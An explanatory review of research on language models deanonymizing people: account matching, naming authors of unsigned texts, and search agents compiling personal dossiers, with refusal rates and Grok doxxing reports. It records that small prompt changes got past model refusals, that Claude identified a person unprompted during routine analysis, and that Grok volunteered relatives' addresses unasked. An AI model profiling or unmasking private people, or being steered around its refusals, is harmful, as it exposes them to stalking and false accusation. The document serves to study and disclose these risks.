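Every tenfold increase in the pool lowers the rate by about nine percentage points. Extrapolating well beyond the pool sizes tested gives a rate of 45% for a million candidates, and a similar extrapolation for the time test gives about 35%.

The three tests also assume that every target has a match in the pool. In practice, many people on one site have no account on the other, so any name the method gives for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues examined this problem with the split Reddit histories and reported at least 9% recall at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 has a match.

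That result requires an error rate of about one in a million. Among a million targets, 100 would have a match and the method would find nine of them. To keep 90% precision, it could name only one wrong person for the other 999,900 targets. The researchers tested about 5,000 people without a match. A single wrong name among them would imply about 200 per million, so the 9% figure must depend on there having been none. But a method that makes one such mistake in 10,000 would also have about a 60% chance of making none in 5,000. Over a million targets, it would give about 100 wrong names along with the nine right ones, for a precision of 8%. The experiment was too small to distinguish between these two error rates.

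### People who do not want to be found

The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to be careful about what else they revealed. According to CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*, none of the people identified in the study were known to be guarding their privacy closely. Lermen and colleagues agree that recall may be lower for typical accounts, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about other people.

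Their own web tests give this argument only limited support. The agent named the wrong person for 7% of the Hacker News users and, in two very small Reddit groups, for 20% of the academics and 3% of the people in the careers forum. Precision would also fall among more careful users, even if the rate of wrong guesses stayed the same. If the agent could identify only 10% of a more careful group of 338 people but still made 25 mistakes, it would have 34 right names and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 58% instead of 90%. An attacker could require stronger evidence but would then identify even fewer people.

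Splitting one person's history also makes the task easier, because that person was using the same site under the same name and had no reason to act differently in each half. Someone who uses a second account to keep a secret may never mention their job or town there. The researchers also left out people who would have been hard to match. Everyone in the film test had mentioned at least one of the same films in both places, and everyone in the time test had written at least 200 comments over at least three years.

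Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently on separate platforms, but reply that the method worked in a range of settings. This reply is only partly convincing, because none of the tests with known answers includes people known to have kept two identities apart.

The models may also have remembered some of the accounts from their training data. The researchers think memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the models did better when they reasoned for longer. But Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning also helps models recall stored facts, so the improvement does not rule out memory. The researchers also argue, more convincingly, that a person whom a model identifies from memory has still lost their anonymity.

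Wen and Li measured the effect of memory more directly. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about people who had answered questions on Reddit under their real names, so they knew the correct answers. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three open-weight models named the right person in 15% to 28% without searching the web, and they can also identify who wrote some unsigned texts this way.

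For six of the setups, Wen and Li kept only the answers the model rated as high or very high confidence, which raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. Success depended heavily on the person's job. On average across the setups, the models confidently identified 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, perhaps because many actors share film credits while a professor's publications are distinctive. Journalists, filmmakers and company founders made up much of the sample, so the results probably overstate the risk to people with less of a public presence.

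The real Anthropic interviews, for which the figure was 3.4%, are a better guide to that risk. But each interview is short, and a pseudonymous account may contain years of comments. Ko and colleagues tested longer records using search histories that the internet company AOL published in 2006. They chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and removed those in which people had searched for their own names. Their agent led them to ten people whose identities they could confirm from public records.

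The AOL users had never linked their searches to their names, which makes this result stronger evidence than the Hacker News test. But the researchers chose these histories because they contained clues, so the result does not mean that one search history in four is identifiable. Linking a history to a name exposes every search the person made about an illness or a lawsuit. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that an agent can then look for more information about the person and compile a dossier.

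There is strong evidence of a practical threat to people who write at length about specialised work under a pseudonym. No one knows how often the method would succeed against someone who deliberately keeps two identities separate, but such people can be exposed. CyberScoop reported that in February 2026 xAI's chatbot Grok revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012. She said her legal name had not been public before.

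### Disclosure and the companies' responses

Lermen and colleagues did not try to identify truly pseudonymous users of Hacker News or Reddit. They did try to identify participants in the Anthropic interviews, because Li had already carried out a deanonymization attack on those interviews. They published no names and withheld the web agent, the matching code and the data. They published the general method because anyone with moderate skills could already do the same with public models, and because withholding it would leave users unaware of the danger. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, works at Anthropic.

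The researchers advised platforms to limit how much user data outsiders can download and to detect automated copying. They doubted that developers could spot misuse, because it involves ordinary tasks such as summarising profiles and ranking candidates. Lermen adds in a blog post, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, that the agents sometimes refused to help, but that small changes to the prompt avoided this.

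A model may identify someone without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models two tables of ten invented people, with one person in both, and asked routine questions such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 picked out the shared person in 70% to 80% of these tests, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 did so in at most 25%.

Li reported the interview problem to Anthropic on 5 December 2025, the day after the company published the data. Li suggested taking the interviews down, at least temporarily, and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

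Li had reason to doubt that all the participants understood this. In the interviews with the general workforce, the AI interviewer had promised that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic revised the dataset's description to clarify what participants had consented to, but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. Wen and Li later notified the company of their matches too. None of these papers records a response from Reddit, LinkedIn or Hacker News.

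## Naming the author of an unsigned text

A model can sometimes name a writer from a single passage, without a search engine or a second account for comparison. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had given o3 a photograph of a beach, shows her unpublished drafts to every new model from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and asks who wrote them. In April 2026 she found that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her as the author.

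### Piper's unpublished drafts

In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper gives the answers she got from three companies' models.

| Passage | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening of a column on a foreign political comedy (125 words) | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| Progress report on a pupil's writing | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
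| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel (about 500 words) | Piper | K.J. Parker | not given |
| University application essay from 15 years earlier | Piper | Piper | not given |

A week before, the previous version of Claude, Opus 4.6, had insisted that Elizabeth Sandifer wrote the film review.

The progress report is probably the most impressive case, because few people would connect notes on a child's essays about Pokémon with a well-known journalist. A political column already narrows the field to political columnists. The application essay is weaker evidence because it describes a debating competition, and Piper accepts that the models may have used that as a clue.

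Chatbots often have information about who is using them, so Piper took precautions. She had memory switched off, kept nothing about herself in her settings and used incognito mode. She got the same result through the programming interface, which bypasses the chat app, and so did a friend on his own computer. The precautions were necessary, as one reader found when repeating the test. Claude kept naming Alexander and Yglesias, and the reader then realised that most of the guesses came from a list of favourite writers in the reader's settings. Once the reader deleted the list, Claude kept answering "Kelsey Piper". Desai and colleagues later saw Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, quote the account holder's email address while identifying the author of a text that the account holder had written.

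A bigger problem than leakage is that Piper's tests don't establish how often Claude attributes other people's text to her, which one needs to know to judge how much its correct answers mean. Piper did try passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and Claude never identified the right friend. For one passage, taken from a private chat channel, it guessed two other members of the channel, one of them Piper. She concludes that friends pick up each other's habits of style, but the result would look the same if Claude readily named her whenever a passage resembled her circle's writing.

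Megan McArdle, another journalist who has published a great deal, had similar success with Opus 4.7. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes her results. To identify her, Claude needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she had started almost 20 years earlier, 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel, and as few as 124 words of the eulogy she gave for her mother.

### Disputed replications

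Patrick Stevens has a small audience, yet he reports in *Claude knows who you are* that Opus 4.7 reliably named him from two paragraphs about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move. He wrote them on 17 April 2026 and thought the model's training data contained at most three passing comments connecting him with the sport. He therefore called the result "a pure stylometric exercise", meaning that the model could identify him only by his style.

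Other people who tried his text got mixed results. Claude guessed Duncan Sabien for one of them, and another gave up after four failures. Within two days, his own success rate had dropped from about 90% to about 15% under what he believed were the same conditions. Claude may have had access to his location in some trials, since a user in Bengaluru found that the app gave Claude the user's approximate location even in incognito mode. Location can't be the whole explanation, because Claude still named him when he routed his connection through Poland.

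He later reported the opposite result for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May. It refused much more often than Opus 4.7 and never named him when it did guess. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to hold back, while others thought the new version was worse at several tasks. Opus 4.8 did name another blogger from 500 words of an unpublished post, so it kept at least some of the ability.

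People also disagreed about what Opus 4.7 was recognising. Many of those who tried the test belong to the rationalist community, a group of writers centred on the forum LessWrong. One of them, Kaj Sotala, gave Opus 4.7 five of his recent articles and asked for the five people most likely to have written each. It put him first every time. The other names were always rationalists or writers close to them, though several of them write quite differently from Sotala. Duncan Sabien appeared in all five lists. The model may have recognised the community first and then used the subject to choose a member. Sotala thought it more likely that the model had recognised him and then listed people it associates with him.

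Naming the author of an unsigned text would be less remarkable if the model were choosing from a small group of likely writers. Picking one person out of 8 billion takes about 33 bits of information, while picking one out of 500 regular writers in a known community takes only about 9. A few signs that English is not the writer's first language could supply several of those 9 bits.

Olli Järviniemi, in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, ran each test several times, so his results show how often the model gave each name. He started with two short messages that revealed little except that the writer was Finnish and was studying the model's ability to identify authors. In 30 attempts, Opus 4.7 gave his name 12 times, a garbled version of it once, and the name of Sotala, another Finnish member of LessWrong, 17 times. When Järviniemi supplied one sentence with almost no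 clues and insisted on a guess, the most common answer was Scott Alexander. The model evidently has a short list of default names, so a correct guess for someone on that list is weak evidence that it recognized their style.

He also found some evidence that style matters. Opus 4.7 named him in 6 of 12 attempts from a passage on the philosophy of science, but in none of 12 after he cut one more sentence, which was oddly constructed and contained nothing specific to him. He had been trimming the passage until the model stopped naming him, so he was bound to reach that point eventually, but chance would not usually produce a drop from six to none in one step. Opus 4.6 named him in only 4 of 24 attempts on four of his texts.

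Nearly all these reports come from people who tested the model on themselves, and people are more likely to write about a success than a failure. One sceptic suggested that a thousand people might try the test every week and only the ten who succeed would report it, announcing the end of anonymity.

### Stylometry before language models

Scholars used stylometry, the measurement of writing style, to identify authors long before chatbots existed. Its most famous success concerns *The Federalist*, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in the 1780s. Hamilton and Madison both had claims to twelve of them. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted common words in the disputed essays and concluded that Madison had very probably written them. Hamilton often used "upon", for example, and Madison hardly ever did. Such words help identify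 a writer because people use them on every subject and rarely think about choosing them.

In 2002 John Burrows proposed a simple measure of the distance between two writers, A and B:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Here n is the number of common words counted, and zᵢ(A) is how many standard deviations A's use of word i is above or below the average for all the writers. The candidate with the smallest distance from the unsigned text is the best guess.

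Even with many candidates, standard techniques can predict the author with "uncomfortably high accuracy", according to Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*. But someone has to list the candidates and collect samples of their writing, and the unsigned text usually has to be fairly long. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, found that language models can identify an author from much shorter literary passages than scholars had thought possible.

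A language model has, in effect, collected the samples during pretraining, because identifying the writer helps it predict the next word. The pseudonymous writer janus measured this effect in a version of GPT-4 that had received no training after pretraining. Given a comment followed by the start of a byline, the model assigned a probability of about 92% to the right name for a comment by the essayist gwern, and about 6% for one by the AI researcher Beth Barnes. Measured in bits, as in the caption example, the model's loss was about 0.1 for gwern's name and 4 for Barnes's, compared with 20 for a blind guess among a million names.

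### A test on 18,677 texts

Desai and colleagues went beyond anecdotes with a large test. They gave every model one text at a time with the same instruction, which asked for the author's name, the evidence for it and a confidence between 0 and 1. The models had to give a best guess even when unsure. They had no tools and saw no other writing by the author. The researchers accessed the models through programming interfaces to keep account details out of the test.

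To rule out memorised answers, the researchers used private texts and new ones. The private texts included the 15,136 reviews for the ICML conference in 2020, and six people contributed 398 of their own reviews for other venues, written between 2015 and 2026. The new texts were stories, research papers, Reddit comments and published journal reviews that appeared after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 came out after the researchers had collected these texts, but its training data ends in June.

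The ICML reviewers had not volunteered, so the researchers restricted access to their reviews. Hal Daumé III, a co-author who had been a programme co-chair of the conference, ran all the experiments on these reviews, with approval from his university's ethics board. His colleagues never saw them. The model providers received the text of each review but no names or identifying data. Daumé scored the answers on his own machines, and the paper reports only totals.

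| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15,136 ICML reviews | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| 398 other private reviews | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| 120 papers on language processing | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| 206 stories | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| 1,258 Reddit comments | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
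| 1,559 published journal reviews | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

The scoring was a little generous. For a paper, naming any co-author counted as correct. For the ICML reviews, an answer counted even if it abbreviated the first name or left out a middle name, and Fable's score falls to 50.2% when an exact match is required.

Fable did best on every kind of text, less than two months after the release of Opus 5.5. DeepSeek's model, the only one with open weights, did very badly. So for now, someone who wants to unmask a writer this way probably needs a commercial model, whose developer can still change how it responds.

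The two Claude models scored lowest on published journal reviews, mainly because many of these reviews were probably AI-written. A detector labelled 770 of them as AI-written, and the models named the human reviewer for only 1–4% of those. Fable named the reviewer for 39.3% of the rest. It named the reviewer for 78% of reviews for the *Nature* family of journals, which tend to use prominent experts. The same paper found that the best models are about as accurate as specialised detectors at telling AI prose from human prose. Opus 5.5 also named the right developer for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

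Naming people was cheap. The researchers estimate that all their naming experiments cost about $2,700, or roughly three cents for each answer in the table. The web agent that Lermen and colleagues built cost $1 to $4 per attempt.

### When to believe the answer

Stated confidence is a useful filter for the two Claude models, Fable and Opus 5.5, but nearly useless for DeepSeek. Among answers given with at least 25% confidence, Fable was right 87% of the time, Opus 5.5 76%, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol about 52% each, and DeepSeek 7%. Across all its answers, DeepSeek reported an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time.

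Fable named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% of its answers on the new texts. At that rate, it would confidently name the wrong person about 3,000 times in a million similar texts.

Another possible filter is to ask several times and look for agreement, as Wen and Li did with the Anthropic interviews. Desai and colleagues ran Fable five times on each of 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same username all five times for 404 of them, and 310 of those names were right (77% precision). Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence, because a model can repeat the same wrong name every time.

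### What gives a writer away

One reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* had written "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher". Fable combined this with the reviewer's specialist argument about whether economic growth makes people happier, which left only a few candidates. It then chose among them using the review's British spelling and slightly non-native syntax. It named the right person with 27% confidence, though no single clue would have been enough.

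Fable named the reviewer in 80% of the published reviews that cited the reviewer's own papers, and in 17% of those that did not. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so avoiding them would protect few reviewers. Fable also named the author more often when the text was longer. It did so for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories.

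An attacker can identify more authors with a list of suspects. ICML published the names of 3,672 of its reviewers in 2020. When the researchers told Fable to choose from this list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84% because some reviewers had opted out of the list, so Fable correctly attributed about nine in ten of the reviews whose authors were listed. Since anybody can download the list, 76% is the more realistic measure of how exposed those reviewers are.

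The researchers tested how much a model can do with the topic alone by giving Opus 5.5 less than the full text and asking who works on the problem or who had reviewed the paper.

| What Opus 5.5 received | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Five keywords from a paper | 12% |
| The paper's title and abstract | 53% |
| The paper's full text | 76% |
| Title and abstract of a paper under review | 2% |
| The full review | 28% |

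Each row for papers counts two guesses, and the test used only 34 papers. A paper's title and abstract reveal a great deal about who wrote it, because few groups work on any one problem, but almost nothing about who reviewed it, because many people could have. To identify reviewers, the model must therefore have used something in the review itself, though that includes the reviewer's opinions and technical knowledge as well as style.

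The models' own explanations don't show how much each of these contributed. Piper found Claude's reasons for naming her "absolute nonsense" and suspected that it made them up afterwards. In the larger study, 96% of about 5,400 factual claims checked in four models' explanations were true, but a model can cite a true fact about someone without having used it to identify them. The explanations did help flag likely errors, since Fable was more likely to be wrong when it mostly described the general layout of a review.

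### Familiarity

The best predictor of whether a model could identify someone was its own rating of how familiar that person's name was. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username, asked for a rating from 0 to 3, and averaged two replies. Fable named the right reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5 named the right writer for 92% of the stories by people whose names it rated as very familiar.

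For Reddit, the researchers compared the ratings with a more obvious measure, the number of times an account had posted in the forum over the past year. In a random pair of accounts, one that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it did not, the identified account had the higher rating 89% of the time and more posts 78% of the time. One model's ratings also predicted another model's successes, which suggests that the ratings reflect how much of a person's writing is on the web rather than a quirk of one model.

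How often Fable identified an ICML reviewer correlated more with the reviewer's presence on the web than with academic standing. The researchers counted how often each reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in an open collection of web text. This count had a correlation of 0.31 with how often Fable identified the reviewer, compared with 0.13 for the reviewer's number of papers and 0.11 for citations.

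More reasoning helped most with people the model had slight knowledge of. The table shows Fable's accuracy on Reddit comments at its lowest and highest reasoning-effort settings.

| Fable's familiarity with the account | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.0% |

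The second row covers only 19 accounts, so its figures are rough. The pattern matches what Calderon and colleagues found for rare facts, and it means that a low rating is a poor guarantee of safety. The main results come from default settings, but a patient attacker can choose a higher setting.

A model that can recognise a writer can sometimes imitate that writer too. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 a username and a forum, but no writing samples, and had it write two comments in that person's style. They then asked it who had written them. For 45% of the 166 accounts that were very familiar to the model and that it had identified from real comments, it named the target for at least one imitation. Because the same model wrote and judged the imitations, the test doesn't show whether they would fool people who know the target.

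### Who is exposed

On Reddit, a writer's risk of being identified rises steadily with activity. The table groups comments by how often the writer had posted in the same forum over a year.

| Posts and comments in the forum | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 69% | 36% |

Accuracy also varied by forum. Fable identified who wrote 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++ but 13% in one about anthropology. The researchers suggest that developers may include more programming discussions in their training data because these improve a model's coding.

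Fable named 26% of the 860 users at least once. This is lower than its 31% score for comments because the most active users wrote more of the comments and were also easier to name. Every comment had at least 200 words, so the sample leans towards people who write at length.

A Reddit comment already displays its author's username, so identifying the author does harm only when the person has posted from a second account to keep something separate. The experiment did not test that case. Someone who opens a new account to ask for help in a forum they have never used is probably closest to the first row of the table, where Fable named one commenter out of 47. The risk of being identified is much higher for someone who uses a new account to complain in the forum where they post every day.

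The researchers grouped fiction writers by the number of ratings their books had on Goodreads, a site for readers. Fable identified who wrote all 34 stories by people with more than 10,000 ratings, half of the stories by those with 1,000 to 10,000, and 4% of the stories by people with no profile on the site. Opus 5.5 also identified senior reviewers more often, naming the author of 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior contributors of private reviews and 23% of those by the other four.

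So most people, like Piper's friends, are safe from this kind of test. An employee who has never published anything can still post an unsigned complaint with little risk that a model will recognise the prose. The complaint may expose the employee in other ways, for example by mentioning facts that a search agent could look up.

### Refusals

The models rarely refused requests made through the programming interface. Fable and Opus 5.5 declined fewer than 2% of the texts, and the other models declined even fewer. Fable refused far more often in Claude Code, where it gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the interface.

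The researchers investigated this difference with 500 Reddit comments and 500 journal reviews, deliberately including more writers familiar to Fable than a random sample would. They tried both their usual detailed instruction and simply asking who wrote the text. In Claude Code, they replaced the standing instructions with their own and disabled the tools.

| Texts and request | Refusals: interface | Refusals: Claude Code | Right names: interface | Right names: Claude Code |
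| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit, detailed | 16 | 199 | 181 | 145 |
| Reddit, plain | 77 | 443 | 157 | 22 |
| Reviews, detailed | 14 | 268 | 134 | 97 |
| Reviews, plain | 22 | 205 | 128 | 47 |

The model and the instructions were the same, so it is unclear why Claude Code declined so much more often. The results show that Anthropic's model can decline this task most of the time, but that it does so far less often when people use it outside Claude Code.

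Frequent refusals also gave authors only limited protection. With the detailed instruction, Fable refused to name the author of 40% of the Reddit comments in Claude Code, but the number of correct names fell by only a fifth, so many of the refusals must have replaced wrong guesses. This fits the reason Fable gave most often, that naming the wrong person could do harm. A model that refuses for this reason is most likely to answer when it is sure of the name, even though those authors most need it to refuse.

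### Rewriting the text

A writer who can't rely on models refusing to identify them might ask a model to rewrite the text first. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to rewrite texts twice, making the style less recognisable but keeping the meaning. They then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the authors, and averaged the results for the two versions.

| Texts | Opus 5.5: original | Opus 5.5: rewritten | Argon: original | Argon: rewritten |
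| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private reviews | 41% | 16% | 41% | 15% |
| Published reviews | 21% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Papers | 35% | 31% | 32% | 25% |

This is also the best evidence in the dispute over topic and style. Rewriting changes the wording and is meant to preserve the content, so any accuracy lost probably depended on style. By that measure, style accounted for more than half of the correct answers on private reviews but only about a tenth of Opus 5.5's correct answers on papers. These shares are approximate, since a rewrite can lose some of the content or keep some of the style. Still, the comparison suggests that both sides of the argument over Opus 4.7 were partly right, and that how much style matters depends on the kind of text.

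Rewriting the texts did the least to hide well-known writers. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of the 34 stories by people very familiar to it, and after rewriting it still identified between 27 and 28 on average. Fable would probably have identified more, given its lead on the originals, but the researchers did not test it on the rewritten texts. Deleting old posts wouldn't help against any of these models, because they have already been trained on those posts.

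## Search agents that compile files on people

A model that has learned nothing about a private person can still look them up. An agent with web access runs a search, reads the results and uses what it finds to decide what to search for next. These are ordinary research skills. The Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* describes how the BBC's investigative reporters used them to study a nationalist vigilante movement in Russia. The reporters built a group of cooperating language models to sift through ten thousand social media posts.

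### How harmless skills add up

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example of how the same skills can expose someone. A student posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a security conference, with the name covered, and mentions that it is their first paper. In another post, the student praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city the post came from. A web search shows the city has only one university. The conference's public list of accepted papers gives the authors in order, with their universities. If only one paper on the list has a first author from that university, the agent has the student's name.

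The student had covered the only detail that looked identifying, so the agent had to reason to find something to search for. Without search, it would have got no further than "a student in this city".

An agent that can write and run code can use more sources. The agent that Paleka and colleagues built tried large numbers of possible web addresses under a known site, which can find pages that an ordinary search misses. It also worked out time zones from Git commits, the timestamped records that programmers create when they save changes to their code. A time zone gives a rough idea of where the programmer was.

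Cross-checking can produce a fact that neither source contains. In one file, the agent dated a volunteer's relationship with a former partner to 2017–2019 and noted that the relationship with the current partner might go back to 2017. The volunteer confirmed that this revealed "infidelity I thought was well hidden". The agent was right, but its conclusion depended on one uncertain date. If the second relationship had begun at the end of 2019, the same reasoning would have produced a false accusation.

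### Files on 140 volunteers

Paleka and colleagues tested their agent only on people who had consented. Two news reports give the detailed figures: Antipov's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab, and *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

The agent started with a person's name and enough extra information to rule out namesakes. It could use any source that the public can query, which according to Antipov included paid databases and services that search the contents of past data leaks. The agent wrote files on about 140 people. The average file had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100.

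Of these volunteers, 89 read their whole file and filled in a questionnaire. On average, they rated the file's accuracy at 8.2 out of 10. The median number of findings that surprised them was 11. About 80% saw at least one fact they thought extremely hard to find, and 27% gave a high rating for how much harm the information could do if it got out.

Some of the findings were very personal:

- The agent worked out one volunteer's home address from his family's email domain, which consisted of an abbreviated street name and a house number. He did not think the address was recorded anywhere on the internet.
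- It identified another volunteer as the child of a colonel, although neither of them had ever written about the connection publicly.
- It found that a third volunteer's father had disappeared from the family home, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know.
- It linked some volunteers to their anonymous accounts, and one file mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution.

Most of these facts are also about somebody else. The volunteers had consented to an investigation, but their parents and former partners presumably had not. Outside the study, too, relatives' posts can reveal a careful person's secrets.

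The volunteers estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to produce a comparable file, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. They were guessing about somebody else's job just after reading a very long document, so their answers are weaker evidence than a direct comparison with people who do the job.

### The comparison with private investigators

For that comparison, Paleka and colleagues hired three professional investigators at an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent had to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on topics such as their families, relationships and homes. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services.

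| | Average cost per person investigated | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigators, after about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent matched the investigators at about one eighteenth of the cost. It also answered 15 questions that none of them could.

Extra spending bought fewer right answers per dollar. With about 12.6 questions per person, the first $16 bought roughly seven right answers at $2.30 each, while the next $54 bought about three more at nearly $19 each. Even those were cheaper than the investigators' answers, which cost about $41 each.

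The price of the agent's work does not include checking it. Paying an investigator $72 to spend an hour verifying the cheaper set of answers would bring the total to $88, which is nearly a third of the investigators' price instead of an eighteenth. A law firm would probably pay for the check, but someone who wants to harass a stranger may not bother.

Seven people is a small sample, and one unusually easy or difficult target could move the averages by several points. The rules also disadvantaged the investigators, who could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some offline sources. The test therefore compares the agent with investigators working at a desk for half a day. Within those limits, the result is strong, because the cost difference is far too large for one odd case to explain.

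The saving matters most for people whom nobody would have paid to investigate. Files on 10,000 people would cost about $1 million at $100 each. By the volunteers' estimate, human investigators would need 300,000 hours for the same job, or about $22 million at $72 an hour. Chen and colleagues built an agent that produced shallower profiles for less than $3 each, typically starting from a name and an affiliation. It finished within ten minutes, with more than 90% factual accuracy. At that price, profiles of the same 10,000 people would cost under $30,000.

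### Errors, namesakes and unusual volunteers

Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their file. But when Paleka and colleagues examined the files of 20 volunteers in detail, they found that only about 3% of the claims were false, and they could not tell whether another 2% or so were true. The two figures are compatible because the files are long. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, a file with about 115 claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one error.

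Some of the agent's errors were absurd. It took a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat to be the profile of a volunteer's sister. In another file, it wrongly accused the volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, an accusation that the volunteer said could ruin a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed in the study could have caused serious harm. On average, a file with 200 claims would contain six false statements, slightly less than one of which could cause serious harm.

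Errors may also cluster, which an average would not show. If an agent wrongly decides early on that an account belongs to its target, everything on the account can enter the file. A namesake's criminal record or bankruptcy would then appear among many true details, which would make it seem more believable. For the volunteers, the agent received information that helped it avoid this mistake by distinguishing them from namesakes. A landlord who types in an applicant's name may not supply such information. The volunteers could also read their files and point out mistakes, but the applicant may never learn that a file exists.

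The volunteers may have been easier to investigate than most people. Git commits reveal time zones only for people who write code, and few families have their own email domain. If many of the volunteers were technical people with long histories online, the agent would find less about a typical person. But people with a lot to hide were probably less likely to volunteer, so the study may also understate how often an agent would find a damaging secret. Only about 89 of the roughly 140 people completed the questionnaire, and they may have found their files more interesting than the others did.

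People can't easily protect themselves from these agents by planting false information. One volunteer tried this by thanking an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changing a birth year and home town on social media, and altering internship dates on LinkedIn. The agent noted in its file that the target was engaging in mild, deliberate obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which was that the agent used 5% more of its budget on checking. This was a single trial, though, and the decoys were deliberately harmless and easy to reverse.

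Paleka and colleagues withheld the agent's implementation because of the risk of misuse. They want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a serious form of misuse and to test for it before releasing a model, as they do for hacking. In the questionnaire, 42% of the volunteers thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, while 14% thought they should usually help.

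### Deep research and Grok

OpenAI had done some of this testing in February 2025 for deep research, a version of o3 that searches the web at length and writes a report with citations. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) warns that details that reveal little on their own may together give "an unexpectedly comprehensive view" of someone's life.

OpenAI had already trained its models to refuse requests for a private person's home address, even if the address was online. Before launching deep research, it had outside red teamers test for privacy and other risks. It updated its rules on personal data, gave the model new safety training and added a blocklist that operates outside the model. It then measured how often the model followed the rules, with and without the safeguards.

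| Test prompts | Without safeguards | Released version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55 written by hand | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 200 generated synthetically | 0.78 | 0.98 |

If each score is the share of prompts handled correctly, failures fell from about 17 to 2 on the first set and from 44 to 4 on the second. This is a large improvement, but like GPT-4o's voice scores, these scores measure how well the model follows OpenAI's rules, not how much it could find out about someone. OpenAI also does not report how many of the prompts asked for a whole profile, the new risk it had described, and how many for a single address.

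PersonQA, another test in the same document, comes closer to measuring this ability, although OpenAI used it to study invented answers. It covers 18 categories of facts about people. Deep research answered 86% of the questions correctly, compared with 55% for o1 and 50% for GPT-4o, and invented fewer answers than either. At least some of the people in the test are well known, so the scores may be lower for private individuals. Still, a model becomes better at compiling files on people as its answers about them become more accurate.

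OpenAI prevented deep research from constructing its own web addresses, so that a malicious page could not trick it into sending out a user's data. This restriction may also make it harder to compile files on people, because it should stop deep research from guessing addresses as the agent in the volunteer study did.

Journalists found far weaker limits in xAI's Grok. For Futurism's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reporters entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures into the free web version and asked for their addresses. For ten of them, Grok immediately gave a correct, current home address. It flatly declined only once. Without being asked, it often also supplied phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives with their addresses. An outdated address or a namesake's address could also do harm by sending a stalker to a stranger's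 home.

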